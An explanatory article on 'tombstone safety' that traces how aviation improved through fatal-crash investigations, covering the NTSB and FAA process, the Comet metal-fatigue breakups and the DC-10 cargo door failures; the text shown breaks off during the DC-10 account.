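# Tombstone safety: how aviation learned from fatal crashes, and what happens to that learning if an AI failure cannot be undone

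## How a plane crash becomes a safety rule

Tombstone safety is the practice of improving safety mainly in response to fatal accidents. The term comes from aviation, where for about a century engineers, airlines and governments have learned much of what they know about safety by investigating crashes. Investigators establish the cause of a crash, and somebody changes a part, a manual or a law so that other aircraft do not fail in the same way. The obvious moral problem is that the lesson comes only after people have died. The method also requires that people survive to learn the lesson and still have aircraft to apply it to, which has always been the case in aviation. It may not be the case for some other technologies, and researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence is one of them.

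### Where the phrase comes from

"Tombstone" began as a criticism. In *Tombstone Agency*, a short history of the phrase, Popik found it in a Massachusetts newspaper from October 1977. James B. King, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, told the paper he had wondered whether the board "really has to be a tombstone agency", meaning one that has to wait for an accident.

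The phrase became famous nineteen years later, with a different target. On June 25, 1996, Congress held a hearing on the crash of a ValuJet airliner in Florida the month before. According to Charles's NPR report *Faa Hearings* (1996), the witnesses included the airline's president, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces US air safety rules, and Mary Schiavo, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation and in effect the FAA's internal auditor. According to the next day's press, Schiavo told Congress that people called the FAA the tombstone agency because it would "wait for a major loss of life" before acting to make flying safer. Schiavo left the post that year and repeated the charge in a book, *Flying Blind, Flying Safe*, accusing the FAA of a "tombstone mentality". Schiavo meant that the agency enforced its regulations after disasters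 instead of before them, according to Government Executive's *Former IG Blasts FAA* (1997).

The criticism applies more to the regulator than to the accident board. An accident board's work begins after an accident, and King was asking whether it might do more. A regulator has inspectors and can withhold certificates or write rules at any time, so if it also waits for a crash, it does so by choice or by neglect. Whether or not the FAA deserved Schiavo's charge, "tombstone safety" describes a good deal of aviation's history.

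### Survivable for whom?

The phrase "survivable accident" has an established technical meaning. Cabin-safety engineers call a crash survivable if the forces on the people aboard stay tolerable, the space around them holds its shape, and they can get out before the fire reaches them. A Department of Transportation status report on a rule for stronger airline seats uses the word this way when it refers to protecting passengers in "survivable impact accidents".

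Here, a "survivable" accident is one that society and the industry outlive and can study, even if everyone aboard dies. This is a wider meaning than cabin engineers give the word. On September 4, 2022, a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane pitched nose-down in cruising flight and hit the water near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. The accident was survivable in the wider sense, and what followed is a typical example of the learning loop, the sequence from accident to safer fleet.

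### From wreckage to probable cause

Investigators start with the wreckage. Metallurgists examine broken parts for signs of fatigue, fire or faulty assembly. Other specialists read the two recorders that airliners carry. The flight data recorder logs the aircraft's movements and the state of its systems, and the cockpit voice recorder records the crew's speech and other sounds in the cockpit. Few laboratories in the world can recover data from a badly damaged recorder, and the NTSB runs one of them. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, it completed work on 529 recorders and other devices that year, from ships and trains as well as aircraft.

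In the Otter's case, the evidence was a missing lock ring. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the ring should have kept a clamp nut from turning. That nut secured the actuator that moves the horizontal stabilizer, the tail surface that controls whether the nose points up or down. Without the ring, the nut unscrewed in flight, the actuator came apart, and the pilot lost control of the aircraft's pitch. Investigators also found that some operators' Otters might have unapproved moisture seals, which made the actuator harder to assemble correctly, and that the maintenance instructions could let an assembly error go unnoticed.

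The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standards for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, which is why American investigators take part in investigations of Boeing crashes abroad. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts may still do that in separate proceedings. The two are kept separate because a mechanic who expects prosecutors to use the investigator's notes as evidence has good reason to say nothing, and later crews would then fly without knowing about a problem the mechanic could have reported.

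Crash investigators need to be independent of the regulator so that they are free to find that it was part of the cause. Congress first gave responsibility for investigating air crashes to the Department of Commerce, in 1926. In 1967 it created the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation, which also housed the FAA. In 1974 it moved the board out of the department, reasoning that no agency could do such work properly unless it was wholly separate from the others.

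The board's formal finding is a statement of "probable cause", which sometimes reads much like blame. In January 2024 a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737-9 flown by Alaska Airlines, because four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Nobody died. The NTSB traced the missing bolts to Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing factor. The finding stays within the spirit of Annex 13 because it has no legal consequences, and the board fines nobody and awards no damages.

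### Who can compel whom

The NTSB may issue advice, called a safety recommendation, at any point in an investigation. It addresses the recommendation to whichever body is best placed to act, such as a regulator, manufacturer, airline or union. Of the 1,357 aviation reports the board issued in 2025, only six led to new recommendations, 39 in all. Many more changes come about informally. The board recorded 320 "safety actions" in aviation that year, its term for improvements that a company or agency makes because of the board's work but without a formal recommendation.

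The board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. By law, the Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days, but can reject them. A manufacturer can also send aircraft owners a service bulletin recommending an inspection, repair or replacement, but owners are not required to follow it unless a regulator makes it compulsory. A careful airline will usually comply, while an owner short of money may put the work off for years, and the aircraft can legally keep flying with the fault.

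So only the regulator can compel changes, and in the United States the FAA has two ways of doing so. The quicker is the airworthiness directive, an order to inspect, modify or ground a type of aircraft. eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), part of the federal code, describes directives as "legally enforceable rules". It allows the FAA to issue one only if the agency finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance and finds that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. One of the agency's safety engineers starts the process by preparing a worksheet, according to FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. The agency then either proposes the directive for public comment or, when the danger is pressing, adopts it at once and takes comments afterwards. Each country's regulator governs the aircraft on its own register,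 though regulators commonly adopt the directives of the country that certified the design.

A directive deals with a fault in a particular product. A broader problem, such as a flaw in how the FAA certifies all new airliners or in how airlines train their crews, requires the agency to change its general regulations through a full rulemaking. The FAA drafts the rule, analyzes its costs and benefits, sends it to the Department of Transportation and the White House for review, takes public comment, and then repeats much of this process for the final version.

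The Otter's three maintenance recommendations needed none of this. De Havilland Canada revised its maintenance manual to require mechanics to fit a new lock ring whenever they repair or dismantle the actuator, clarified the steps for assembling and checking it, and warned every operator about the unapproved seals. On April 15, 2026, the NTSB closed the three recommendations as satisfied. The process took three years and seven months from the crash, with a manufacturer willing to act and a remedy that was mostly written instructions and warnings.

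### How often, and how fast

By the NTSB's own count, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967. That figure covers railways, roads, ships and pipelines as well as aviation, and it excludes open recommendations, which tend to include the disputed ones. The FAA's record for 2025 looks worse. The board closed nine recommendations to the agency as acceptably answered and six as unacceptably answered, and at the end of the year another 60 were still open with a response the board considered unacceptable. Fifteen closures are too few to give a reliable rate, and the yearly counts are themselves somewhat uncertain. For all modes of transport together, the annual report gives 113 acceptable closures in 2025, while the NTSB's website gives 67.

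One of the six refusals concerned sightseeing flights. In 2019 the board asked the FAA to hold all commercial air tours in airplanes and helicopters to one set of national standards, ending an exception that lets some operate under looser rules. The FAA replied that it had since done enough by requiring commercial air tour operators to run safety management systems, which are formal procedures for spotting and controlling hazards. The NTSB disagreed, noted that the FAA planned no further action, and closed the recommendation. In another case the FAA rewrote its regulation on safety assessments for new airliner designs, but the board thought the new text still did not address the hazard behind the recommendation, that somebody might cross the wires of a landing gear's antiskid system.

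Once the FAA agrees to make a rule, the process takes between three and a quarter and five years if it runs exactly to plan. Preparatory work takes between three months and two years. An undated FAA planning chart gives an "optimal" time of 36 months for the rest. About 20 of those months are for drafting the proposal, clearing it and collecting comments, and the other 16, a limit Congress set, are for dealing with the comments and publishing the final rule. Reviews by the Secretary of Transportation's office and the White House budget office take up nine of the 36 months.

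The latest measurements of how long FAA rulemaking takes are in *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, on 76 significant rules from fiscal years 1995 to 2000. The median time from the formal start to the final rule was two and a half years, but six rules took ten years or more, as AIN's *GAO* (2007) also reported. Much of the delay came before the formal start. The FAA began work within six months on about a third of the rules that the NTSB had recommended, but took at least five years to begin on another third. Reforms in 1998 were meant to speed up the process, but the median time rose afterward. These figures are a quarter of a century old, and the FAA may be slower or faster now.

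Rulemaking can be slow even when Congress orders it. A 1987 statute required the Secretary of Transportation to begin a rulemaking on the stronger seats mentioned above. The FAA opened the project that December, but the rule was still unfinished in February 2005, when the Department of Transportation sent the draft final rule back to the agency. The process has not become easier recently. According to *Regulatory Alert*, a notice to members of the American Association of Airport Executives, a new department rule bars the FAA from issuing a regulation unless the benefits exceed the costs or there is a compelling safety need. The FAA must also name ten existing burdens for repeal before it adds a significant new one.

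### What the loop takes for granted

Despite its delays, the loop works because of conditions that people in aviation can take for granted. Investigators must be alive, free to go to the site, and able to send evidence to laboratories. A crash kills people in the aircraft and sometimes people on the ground, but it leaves the NTSB, the manufacturer and the airline's maintenance department intact.

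Investigators also need evidence, which can be missing even when the accident is small and the wreck is in plain view. In October 2024 a streetcar in Somerville, Massachusetts, ran through a double red signal at 26 miles an hour over the limit and derailed. It had no camera facing the operator, so the NTSB could not determine why the operator had failed to stop, which was the most useful question to answer. The transit authority has since begun installing cameras on all its streetcars, which will help with the next derailment.

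There must also be other aircraft of the same kind that are still flying and can be repaired. Under federal regulations, the FAA can issue a directive only if the fault is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. A lesson about one Otter's lock ring is useful because other Otters have the same part. The sociologist John Downer adds that designs must change slowly enough for lessons from old ones to apply to new ones.

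Last, somebody must have the authority to impose the remedy and enough time to do so. Aviation can tolerate a process that takes three years when it goes well and ten when it goes badly, because the delay risks another crash of the same kind. That risk may be dreadful, and Schiavo was right to be angry about it, but a second crash leaves the investigators, the regulator and the remaining fleet as able to act as they were after the first.

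## The Comet breakups of 1953 and 1954

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, entered service with the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on May 2, 1952. Within two years, three Comets had broken up in the air, killing 99 people. De Havilland had tested the aircraft well beyond what any regulator required, but a weakness that those tests had seemed to rule out caused at least one of the breakups, and probably two. Investigators found the weakness because they could raise wreckage from the seabed and test other Comets.

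### An airliner outside experience

For a jet airliner to be profitable, de Havilland had to fly it above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the day flew. People cannot breathe the air at that height, so the cabin has to be kept at a higher pressure than the air outside. In the Comet the difference, which engineers wrote as P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 percent more than usual. The cabin expanded very slightly on each climb and contracted on each descent.

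The fullest account is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), written by the judge Lord Cohen with three technical assessors. British rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at one and a third times its working pressure and not to burst below twice that pressure. De Havilland designed for two and a half times the working pressure and tested two large sections of cabin to twice the working pressure. The company believed that a cabin undamaged by that test would never fail from repeated pressurization in service, and the Air Registration Board, which set Britain's airworthiness requirements, agreed. They were inferring that a cabin able to withstand high pressure could also withstand repeated pressurization, and nobody had checked this by pressurizing a complete Comet cabin thousands of times.

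### Calcutta and the storm

On May 2, 1953, a year to the day after the first passenger service, a Comet left Calcutta for Delhi, flew into a severe thunderstorm and came down in flames six minutes after takeoff. All 43 people aboard died. An Indian court of inquiry reported on May 26 that the structure had failed in the squall, either because the gusts were too strong or because the pilot had overcontrolled the aircraft. Investigators at the site found no sign of sabotage, lightning, bad workmanship or defective material, according to the accident archive BAAA. But the court did not know which part had failed first, and it recommended a closer study of the wreckage to find out, according to FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*.

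The storm may have hidden a first warning of metal fatigue. Brady, a forensic structural engineer, asks whether it masked the true cause of the Calcutta crash, and the FAA counts that aircraft among those with metal fatigue, while noting that the official cause "has never been anything other than the storm". Cohen saw no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian court's finding. The altitude supports Cohen's view, because the aircraft was climbing to only 7,500 feet, where even a cabin kept at sea-level pressure would have carried less than half the pressure load it bore at cruising height. Gusts may still have broken a structure that cracks had already weakened. At the time, the storm seemed a sufficient explanation, and nobody suspected the cabin.

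De Havilland ran a fatigue test that summer because of new draft requirements for pressurized cabins. It took the front section of cabin from its earlier tests and pressurized it to working pressure about 16,000 more times. In September, after about 18,000 cycles in all, the skin failed at the corner of a window. No Comet had made more than about 800 pressurized flights when the test began, and the company expected an aircraft to make about 10,000 in its life, so it concluded that the cabin was safe by a wide margin.

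### Elba, and repairs by guesswork

On January 10, 1954, a Comet bound from Rome to London was approaching 27,000 feet in good weather when its radio message to another BOAC aircraft broke off mid-sentence. The wreckage fell into the sea off Elba, and all 35 people aboard died. BOAC voluntarily suspended its Comet services at once, while the government left the Comet's certificate of airworthiness in force.

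A committee of engineers from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board then listed everything that might have destroyed the aircraft: vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue, a burst cabin and an engine fire. Fatigue and a burst cabin were close to the truth, but the committee looked for fatigue mainly in the wing, where cracks had just appeared on a test aircraft, and worried that the cabin might burst because a window panel gave way. De Havilland's designers thought the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about the metal around the windows. The committee considered fire the most likely cause, but engineers modified the fleet to guard against every cause on the list. They also put steel plate around the turbines in case a blade broke off, which had never happened.

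Engineers can prevent an accident from recurring without knowing its cause, but only if that cause is among the ones they fix. Lord Brabazon, the chairman of the Air Registration Board, told the minister that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory cause for the Elba accident and that Elba and Calcutta might have had a common cause, but it still recommended a return to normal service. Brady describes mounting commercial and political pressure to resume flights. Comets began carrying passengers again on March 23, 1954, while most of the Elba aircraft's cabin was still on the seabed.

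Sixteen days later, on April 8, a Comet on charter to South African Airways left Rome for Cairo and broke up near Naples, close to the top of its climb to 35,000 feet. All 21 people aboard died. Engineers had modified this aircraft after Elba, and in February they had pressurized its cabin to one and a third times P without finding anything wrong. The Elba aircraft had passed the same test two months before it crashed. Such a test shows that a cabin is strong enough when tested, but not how many more flights it can make.

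BOAC immediately grounded its Comets again, and this time the government withdrew the type's certificate. Cohen later held that nobody was to blame for resuming flights, because no country normally grounded a type over a single unexplained accident. His account of the custom is fair, but it also shows what was wrong with the custom. Regulators have since had to decide again whether to keep a type flying before its fault is fixed, most notoriously with the Boeing 737 MAX.

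### The water tank at Farnborough

Metal can break under a load it would easily bear once, if the load comes and goes often enough. This is called metal fatigue. A small crack forms and lengthens with each cycle until the remaining metal can no longer carry the load. The higher the stress relative to the metal's breaking strength, the fewer cycles this takes. Steel can generally withstand small repeated loads indefinitely, but most aluminum alloys have no such safe level.

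Metal fatigue was known long before 1954. The consultancy Aerossurance's article *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* dates the first publication on it to 1837. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the government's lawyer opened the public inquiry by citing a Nevil Shute novel in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. But engineers associated fatigue with parts that vibrate or flex constantly, such as engines and wings. A cabin goes through one main pressure cycle per flight, and few engineers imagined that a thousand or so cycles could be enough to cause fatigue failure.

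That depends on how high the stress is, and it is much higher around an opening than elsewhere. Pressure pulls the fuselage skin taut. The metal cannot carry that pull across a hole, so the load shifts to the metal on either side, and most of all to the metal around the corners. Engineers call this a stress concentration. A rivet or bolt hole near the corner adds a second, smaller concentration where the stress is already high.

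Ten days after the Naples crash, Sir Arnold Hall, the director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided to test a complete cabin. His staff took a Comet that had been in service, registered G-ALYU, built a tank around its fuselage and filled both with water. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it splits without much violence. A burst with air inside would have been equivalent to a 500-pound bomb and would have destroyed the evidence of where it started. Pumps raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights, while loads on the wings simulated gusts. About every thousand simulated flights, the team raised the pressure to one and a third times P.

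The aircraft had made about 1,230 real flights before it went into the water tank. After about 1,830 simulated flights, which brought the total to 3,060, the cabin burst at the corner of an escape hatch near the front. The metal there showed fatigue, and algae from the water had stained the crack, so the crack must have been open for several test cycles before the cabin burst.

The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurized flights, and the Naples aircraft 900. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought that if 3,000 flights was a typical life, two aircraft were unlikely to both fail at around 1,000. The Farnborough engineers replied that structures built to the same drawings vary widely in how long they last. At high stress, the longest-lived may last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived, and among the three Comets the ratio was little more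 than three. With only one test, nobody could know whether G-ALYU was typical or unusually strong. The tank test was also less severe than real service because it left out engine vibration and the jolts of landing. Farnborough's head of structures estimated that the 3,060 cycles in the tank were equivalent to about 2,500 real flights.

Tye thought the tank test alone showed that fatigue was possible but not necessarily probable, and that the case rested on eliminating every other cause. Much of the evidence for doing so came from the wreckage. The Royal Navy had been searching off Elba since January, using underwater television cameras for the first time in such a search. After the tank test, the Farnborough engineers reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some pieces clear, and extended the search back along the flight path toward Rome. In August an Italian fishing boat brought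 up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole. Scratches and paint marks on the wings confirmed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still whole. By the end of the month the searchers had recovered about 70% of the aircraft.

The Naples aircraft lay under more than 3,000 feet of water, too deep to salvage. Farnborough declined to give a definite cause for its loss, and Cohen said only that it was "at least possible" that the cause was the same as for the Elba aircraft. If the Elba aircraft had also fallen into deep water, investigators would have had the tank result but very little wreckage with which to answer Tye's objection to it.

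### Why the maker's test reached 16,000

De Havilland's test section had lasted more than five times as long as G-ALYU. To find out why G-ALYU had failed so early, the Farnborough engineers glued strain gauges around its openings after de Havilland had repaired it. They estimated a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin under normal pressure, against a breaking strength of about 65,000. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but Cohen's assessors pointed out that this was an average over two or three inches of metal near the corner, so the two figures did not conflict. Cracks start where the stress is highest, and an average does not show that peak.

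De Havilland reasonably objected that if the stress was 43,000 at P, it should have been 86,000 at 2P, well above the breaking strength, yet the test section had survived 2P. The assessors replied, in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report, that the metal is ductile. As the pressure rises toward 2P, the metal at the corner reaches its elastic limit before the rest of the skin does. From then on it stretches permanently instead of taking its full share of the extra load, so the stress never reaches 86,000. When the pressure is released, the surrounding skin springs back to its original size and squeezes the metal at the corner, which is now slightly too long for its place. The next time the cabin is pressurized, the pull has to overcome that squeeze first, so the peak stress at normal pressure is markedly lower than it was when the cabin was new, and the metal lasts longer.

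Before the 16,000 cycles began, the company had tested the cabin section twice at double the working pressure and nearly twenty times at pressures between the working pressure and double that. G-ALYU had never been above one and a third times the working pressure, and neither the Elba nor the Naples aircraft had been to double. The company had thus measured the fatigue life of a cabin that its own strength tests had made more resistant to fatigue. Brady writes that every Comet was tested to twice its working pressure before it entered service. This mistake is important because such testing would have given the whole fleet the same improved corners as the specimen.

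Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry that he had known overloading might lengthen the specimen's life. He had thought 16,000 cycles was so many that the effect did not matter, and Cohen found this reasonable given what was known at the time.

Overpressure was probably not the whole explanation. The assessors called it partial and said there could be no direct proof. A stiff bulkhead closed the open end of the test section near those windows and might have changed the stresses around them. The section also had no wings, so the test could not include the effects of wing bending. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, described a later tank test on another Comet, G-ALYR, with cabin pressure as the only load. Its first failure came after about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU's, and its cracks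 grew about a quarter as fast. They concluded that full-scale tests are likely to overstate how long an aircraft will last in service because of the simplifications that make them practicable.

### The square windows

The first fracture in the Elba wreckage was in the roof, although the popular story blames the Comet crashes on square passenger windows and the FAA itself blames "squarish windows". The fracture was at one of two small openings for the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation instrument. Cohen thought it had probably started at a bolt hole near a corner of the rear opening. It could also have started at the opposite corner, from a small crack made during manufacture, which de Havilland's workers had tried to contain by drilling a hole at its end. G-ALYU failed at an escape hatch. Aerossurance notes that nobody has found out where the Naples aircraft failed.

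Still, the passenger windows were a weakness. De Havilland's specimen had failed at a window, and the G-ALYR test produced cracks at nine windows and two escape hatches, but none at the aerial openings. If the fleet had kept flying, a passenger window would probably have burst eventually.

The popular version's biggest error is to blame the shape of the windows alone. They were rectangles with corners rounded to a radius of three inches, and every crack that Atkinson and colleagues found had started at a rivet hole, not at the edge of the window. The holes were countersunk so that the rivet heads would lie flush, which left a sharp edge in thin metal. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, add that notches in the fuselage frames raised the stress further at the probable origin of the Elba failure, and that the cabin had no straps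 to stop a crack from running along the line between those notches. De Havilland proposed thicker skin and stronger, redesigned openings, rather than simply rounding off the windows, to lower the general stress enough that ordinary small manufacturing flaws would be harmless.

### From safe life to damage tolerance

The Air Registration Board announced during the inquiry that it would require fatigue tests on complete cabins. It wanted at least two airframes of each new type, one to test for strength and the other for fatigue. Under a British requirement of July 1, 1956, the fatigue test had to use a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". De Havilland published what it had learned and discussed it with foreign companies, including competitors. The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in October 1958, a few weeks before Boeing's 707 made its first scheduled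 Atlantic crossing.

A larger change was in how engineers designed against fatigue. The Comet was a safe-life design, meaning that its makers calculated how long the structure would last without significant cracking and planned to repair or replace parts before then. This fails if the calculation is wrong, and the Comet's was wrong by a factor of about ten. In the late 1950s airliner manufacturers turned to fail-safe design, in which engineers assume that something will crack anyway. They give the load more than one path through the structure, so that if one part breaks, its neighbors can hold until an inspector finds the damage. This depends on the damage being visible early enough for the inspector to find it. The G-ALYR test gave reason to worry about that, because about 90% of the metal's fatigue life had gone by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long.

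Military aviation was slow to apply the lesson. The US Air Force had approved its B-47 bomber on tests of static strength alone, and in March and April 1958 it lost four to fatigue. It then adopted safe-life design backed by full-scale fatigue tests, just as airliner manufacturers were moving away from that approach. On December 22, 1969, an F-111 fighter-bomber with only 107 flight hours lost its left wing on a training flight, in a maneuver that imposed less than half its design load. A steel fitting at the wing's pivot had left the factory with a flaw almost an inch long, which every inspection had missed. Safe-life calculations assume that a part is sound when it enters service, so they could not account for this flaw.

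The Air Force responded with damage-tolerant design, which became mandatory for its aircraft in the mid-1970s. Designers must assume that a new structure already contains a flaw about the size an inspector might miss, and calculate how fast it will grow. The flaw must not become dangerous within two inspection intervals if the part can be inspected, or within two full design lives if it cannot. Civil authorities later adopted damage tolerance too, but according to Wanhill and colleagues, they do not accept that a part qualifies if it cannot be inspected.

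Accidents had meanwhile exposed the limits of fail-safe design in airliners. On May 14, 1977, a Dan-Air 707 freighter was about to land at Lusaka, Zambia, when the right side of its horizontal tail came off. The spar that broke had several separate members so that, in principle, the others could carry the load if one failed. A fatigue crack grew in the upper member, where the designers had not expected one. The tail inspection that Boeing recommended took less than half an hour and was too cursory to reveal a partial crack there. The damage became visible once the member had broken through, but the rest of the spar failed before anyone inspected it.

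The Lusaka accident also resembled the Comet breakups. Boeing had stiffened the tail for this heavier version of the 707 by changing much of its upper skin from aluminum to steel, and the rules did not require the company to repeat the full-scale fatigue test. When engineers ran one after the crash, the tail failed as it had at Lusaka. Authorities now require such tests for derivative designs as well as new ones. The accident also led them to order extra inspections of aging aircraft.

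On April 28, 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 had just reached 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of its cabin roof and walls tore away. Clarabelle Lansing, a flight attendant, was swept out and was the only person to die. The pilots landed the plane with the passengers strapped into their seats in the open air.

Boeing had designed the fuselage for this kind of damage. Downer (2010) explains in *Anatomy of a Disaster* that straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. If the skin tore, the straps were supposed to turn the crack aside so that a single panel flapped open and let the air out gently. Boeing allowed for a tear up to 40 inches long, but assumed there would be only one crack in otherwise sound metal. This aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 landings, and the glue joining the sheets of skin had failed. Salt moisture had crept in, and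 the rivets were carrying loads meant for the glue. Small cracks grew from many rivet holes along the same row and suddenly joined up. The straps could not stop them because the glue holding the straps had failed too.

The Aloha accident, unlike the Comet breakups, came after explicit warnings. Boeing had sent airlines service bulletins about the glued joints in 1972, 1974 and 1987, and the FAA had made some inspections compulsory in 1987. Less than a year before the accident, the engineer Swift had described the danger of many small cracks linking up. Wanhill and colleagues blame the airline's poor maintenance for the failure to find the cracks. Aloha maintained that it had complied with every FAA requirement, and Downer puts more weight on the failure of the straps, a safeguard that engineers had good reason to trust. Both accounts can be true, because better inspections would probably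 have saved the aircraft, and the straps were meant to protect it when inspections fell short.

Manufacturers and regulators have since treated widespread cracking as a hazard of aging aircraft that repeated inspection and repair may not control. In 2011 the FAA introduced a "limit of validity" for large airliners, under which the manufacturer must use full-scale fatigue tests to establish when such cracking begins. In effect, this gives a fail-safe aircraft a safe life as well.

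## The DC-10 cargo door, from a survived failure to 346 deaths

De Havilland learned only after people had died that a Comet cabin could fail from fatigue. McDonnell Douglas and the FAA had a much clearer warning about the rear cargo door of the DC-10, a wide-body airliner with three engines. On June 12, 1972, the door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and all 67 people aboard survived. On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door outside Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

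Investigators of the Windsor accident had nearly all the evidence they could want. The crew had survived and could describe what happened, the aircraft was back in Detroit, and most of the door was lying in a field. Within four weeks the NTSB had told the FAA how to prevent another such accident. The learning loop failed at the next step, when the FAA had to decide whether to require airlines to change the door.

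### How the door was meant to lock

Many aircraft doors work as plugs, opening inward so that cabin pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outward, which left more room for cargo but meant that cabin pressure tended to push them open.

Closing the rear door took two steps. First, a baggage handler ran an electric motor that extended a shaft, turned a tube and swung four hook-shaped latches around rollers on the door sill. The latches were secure only if the motor drove them past their midpoint, or "over center". The wire clasp on a preserving jar works the same way. Once it snaps past its midpoint, pressure on the lid pulls it tighter. If the motor stopped short, cabin pressure would push the latches back toward open, and the load would pass through the linkage to the two bolts holding the motor's bracket to the door.

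Next, the handler pulled down a handle on the outside. This slid a locking pin behind each latch, closed a small vent door in the cargo door, and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches were not fully closed, they were supposed to block the pins. The handle would then stick out, the vent door would stay open so that the aircraft could not pressurize, and the light would stay on.

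A single linkage worked all three of these warnings, and it could bend, so one hard push on the handle could hide every sign that the door was unlocked. *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973), the NTSB's report on the Windsor accident, describes tests in which McDonnell Douglas found that a force of about 120 pounds would stow the handle even though the pins had not engaged. The linkage flexed and the vent door closed. The bent tube also touched the warning light's switch, which had to move less than an eighth of an inch to turn the light off.

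Even an open vent door might not have prevented the Windsor failure. In another test, the company left it open and found that a nylon baggage curtain could seal the gap well enough to hold a pressure difference of about 5 pounds per square inch. The company estimated that 4.5 pounds had been enough to shear the two bolts at Windsor.

### Why the floor collapsed

When a DC-10's cargo door came off, the resulting damage to the cabin floor was much more dangerous than the loss of the door itself, which an aircraft can fly without.

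In normal flight, the cabin and the hold are at the same pressure, so the air pushes equally on both sides of the floor between them, and the floor has to carry only people, seats and fittings. John Fielder, who co-edited a book on the aircraft, explains in *DC-10 Case* that a floor strong enough to withstand cabin pressure would be too heavy to be economical. If the cargo door fails in flight, the hold loses its air almost at once while the cabin above is still pressurized. A pressure difference of 4.5 pounds per square inch pushes down with about 650 pounds of force on every square foot of floor.

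Vents in the floor reduce this load by letting cabin air follow the hold's air out. All the DC-10's cargo compartments had vents except the rear one. The cables from the cockpit to the tail and the tail engine ran through the floor beams above this compartment. McDonnell Douglas had built redundancy into the flight controls, including three hydraulic systems to move the control surfaces. All three remained intact at Windsor, but the pilots still depended on the cables to carry their commands to the tail, and a collapsing floor could cut several of them at once.

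This had already happened on the ground in July 1970, when a rear cargo door blew off a DC-10 during a pressure test and the floor collapsed and destroyed the cables to the tail, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009). FAA inspectors knew about the failure, and the agency ordered McDonnell Douglas to fix it, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*.

### The knee on the handle

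American Airlines Flight 96, flying from Los Angeles to New York, stopped in Detroit on June 12, 1972. The handler closing the rear cargo door heard the latch motor stop but could not close the handle with normal force, so he pushed it with his knee. The handle closed, but the vent door sat slightly crooked. He pointed this out to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure, and the warning light in the cockpit did not come on.

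Low voltage had stopped the latch motor too soon. Three airlines had already reported motors failing for this reason, and on May 30, McDonnell Douglas had issued a service bulletin recommending thicker wire. In the bulletin, the company described the fault as a cause of flight delays, which occurred when handlers had to latch the doors by hand. American had not yet changed the wire on this aircraft.

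At 11,750 feet the two bolts sheared and the door blew open. Dust flew into the pilots' faces, the rudder pedals jammed to the left, and the thrust levers moved back almost to idle. Captain Bryce McCormick, who had 56 hours' experience on the DC-10, thought they had hit another aircraft. The floor had partly fallen into the hold, cutting a rudder cable and two of the four elevator cables. The other two still worked, but the sagging floor pulled on them, so the pilots had to use much more force than usual. McCormick could not use the rudder or control the tail engine, so he used the two wing engines to help hold the nose up. The DC-10 landed at Detroit nineteen minutes after the door opened, veered off the runway and ran alongside it for 2,800 feet. The first officer steered it partly back with uneven reverse thrust. Eleven people had minor injuries, mostly from the escape slides.

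McCormick's flying and the cabin layout together saved the aircraft. The part of the floor that failed was under a lounge with a bar and no passenger seats, and no passengers were there at the time.

### The directive the FAA did not issue

The NTSB sent the FAA two recommendations on July 6. In A-72-97, it asked the FAA to require a change that would make it "physically impossible" to put the handle and vent door in their locked positions unless the pins were fully engaged. In A-72-98, it asked the FAA to require vents between the cabin and the rear hold. The board did not yet know why the latches had not closed fully, but told the FAA that this mattered less than the failure of the safeguards that should have prevented the aircraft from taking off with an unlocked door. It also said that a sudden loss of pressure in the hold "for any reason" should not endanger the flight.

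John Shaffer, the FAA administrator, replied the next day. He wrote that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flight hours and would carry out two service bulletins within 300 hours. One was the bulletin on thicker wire. The other, dated June 19, added a viewing port about an inch across so a handler could see one of the locking pins. Shaffer said further changes were under consideration, but complete venting might not be feasible.

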